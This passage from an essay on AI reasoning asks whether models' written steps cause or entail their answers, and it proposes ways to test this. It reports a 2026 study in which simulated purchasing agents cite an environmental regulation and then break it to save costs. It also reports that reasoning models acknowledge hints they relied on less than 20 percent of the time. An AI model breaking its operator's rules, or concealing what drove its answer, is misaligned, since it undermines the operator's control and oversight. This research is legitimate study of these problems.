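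Written reasoning can also help a model without being valid. Højer cites a 2025 study by Stechly and others in which meaningless reasoning traces still improved performance on certain tasks, possibly because any extra text gives the model more forward passes to compute with. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) suggests that the form of the steps may matter at least as much as their content. A written step can therefore help cause an answer that doesn't follow from it, so researchers have to test separately whether the steps cause the answer and whether they entail it.

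The models in these two editing experiments had at most 9 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 may use their working differently.

### Citing a rule while breaking it

Written-out reasoning often quotes the rule that applies, but this does not always mean that the model applied it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, report many cases in which models quoted a rule and did the opposite. They had twelve models play a company's purchasing assistant in a simulated Slack workspace. The system prompt told the assistant to keep costs down and included an environmental regulation for purchases over $1,000. In its clearest version, the regulation required suppliers to have ISO 14001 certification. The cheapest supplier without the certification charged $2,800 for the order, and the cheapest with it charged $5,200.

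When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was 2,400 dollars. When the prompt described the regulation in neutral terms with a small fine and an employee mentioned a deadline, compliance fell to 9 percent or less in every model.

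The researchers collected 6,743 cases in which the assistant chose an uncertified supplier. In 96.0 percent of them (94.5 percent in an earlier draft by Okamoto and colleagues), the assistant mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning. Usually it openly presented its choice as an exception to the regulation, and otherwise it mentioned the regulation without discussing the conflict. In the remaining 4.0 percent, it gave only reasons such as price and delivery time.

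These results are poor evidence that the models failed to infer what the rule required. An assistant that writes "the regulation requires a certified supplier, but we need the toner tomorrow" seems to have reached the right conclusion and then recommended something else. Some of the 6,743 choices didn't break the rule as the prompt stated it, because one version of the prompt stated only that a regulation covered such purchases, and another added that the regulation wasn't mandatory.

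However, the mention alone doesn't show that the model tested the condition. The words "regulation" and "purchase" in the prompt might be enough to produce a sentence about rules. A tester could check by raising the threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 dollars, so that the rule no longer covers the order. A model that compared the price with the threshold would stop calling its choice an exception, while one repeating a familiar phrase might still apologize for breaking the rule.

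If the assistant names the supplier before giving its reasons, those written reasons can't have caused the choice, because the model produces its text from left to right. A model can also use information it never mentions. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 study by Chen and others in which reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20 percent of the time.

Okamoto and colleagues sorted the reasoning only for choices of uncertified suppliers. Without the same figures for compliant choices, nobody can tell from this study whether an assistant that mentions the rule is more likely to follow it. The 96 percent is still useful to a company that reviews its assistant's messages, because a reviewer could find most of the exceptions by reading the messages.

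### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check whether written steps entail their conclusion. Lean, a programming language for this purpose, accepts a proof only if every step follows by its built-in rules. Modus ponens looks like this:

`example (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p`

Here `h` is a proof of "if P then Q", `p` is a proof of P, and `h p` applies `h` to `p` to give a proof of Q. If someone has a proof `q` of Q and tries to prove P by writing `h q`, Lean rejects it, because `h` accepts only a proof of P. The checker applies such steps without a further premise permitting them, so Carroll's regress does not arise.

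On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released new mathematical results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The cause was a sign error in one proof. So an argument can look convincing enough to publish even though its conclusion doesn't follow from its steps.

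If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new. Lean's check also doesn't show how the model found the proof. A program that printed random symbols until Lean accepted them would produce an equally valid proof, though it would probably never finish. The model may have derived each line from earlier ones, or guessed many times and kept what worked. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results, but these summaries are also text and may not show how the model found the proofs.

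The proofs are still relevant to the dispute about regularities, because if a result is correct and nobody had proved it before, the model can't have copied the proof from its training text. A defender of the regularities view could reply that the model recombined familiar patterns of proof, but would then have to say which patterns count as mere regularities.

A company can do the same for any rule that an ordinary program can check, such as the 500-dollar limit on orders. If the program rejects every wrong flag, the company gets reliable compliance without knowing whether the model inferred anything.

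### Editing one premise in a derivation

The experiment with made-up names scored only the final answer, and the edited step contradicted the prompt. A better experiment would avoid the contradiction and check every line. The prompt would contain only rules, and a program would insert the facts while the model was writing. For example:

- If the letter is a vowel, the lamp is on; otherwise it is off.
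- If the number is greater than 5, the box is red; otherwise it is blue.
- If the lamp is on, the door is open; otherwise it is shut.
- If the box is red, the key is iron; otherwise it is brass.
- If the key is iron and the door is open, output dog; otherwise output cat.

The researchers would let the model write a full derivation with the number 7. They would then change the 7 to a 3, delete everything below it and let the model continue from there.

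| Line | Original | After the edit | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter (inserted) | e | e | comes before the edit |
| Lamp | on | on | comes before the edit |
| Number (inserted) | 7 | 3 | this is the edit |
| Box | red | blue | yes |
| Door | open | open | no |
| Key | iron | brass | yes |
| Output | dog | cat | yes |

Two scores are necessary. The first is the percentage of the lines which should change that take the right new value, and the second is the percentage of the lines which should stay the same that do. A model that repeated its old derivation would score 0 on the first and 100 on the second, and one that reversed every line after the edit would score the opposite. The door line comes between the box and the key so that a model can't do well by changing whatever is nearest to the edit.

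Further edits would catch other shortcuts. Changing the 7 to an 8 should change nothing below it. If the letter is b, the door is shut and the output is "cat" for any number, so changing the 7 to a 3 should affect the box and the key but not the output. A test that scored only the final answer would miss whether the box and the key changed correctly. The researchers should also use many sets of rules with the colours, metals and output words assigned at random, so that the model can't rely on familiar pairings.

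High scores would show that the model's later lines respond to the right premises, but not that it uses the lines in between, because it could work out the key directly from the number each time. To test this, the researchers would leave the number at 3, change the next line from "blue" to "red" and let the model continue. If it writes "iron", it has used the written line, and if it writes "brass", it has probably gone back to the number. It might also write that the box should be blue. The researchers should count such corrections separately, since the model can make them only if it has compared the line with the rule. They wouldn't need an alignment map, because the intermediate result is a written word that they can read and change directly.

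Finally, they should repeat the experiment with 5, 50 and 500 rules, and compare full derivations with immediate answers and with meaningless filler of the same length. With five rules, a model may do equally well in all three conditions, because one pass is enough. If only full derivations stay accurate as the chains of rules grow, and changing "blue" to "red" still changes the key, then the written steps carry out part of the inference. If filler works just as well, the model needs the extra passes but not the content of the derivation.
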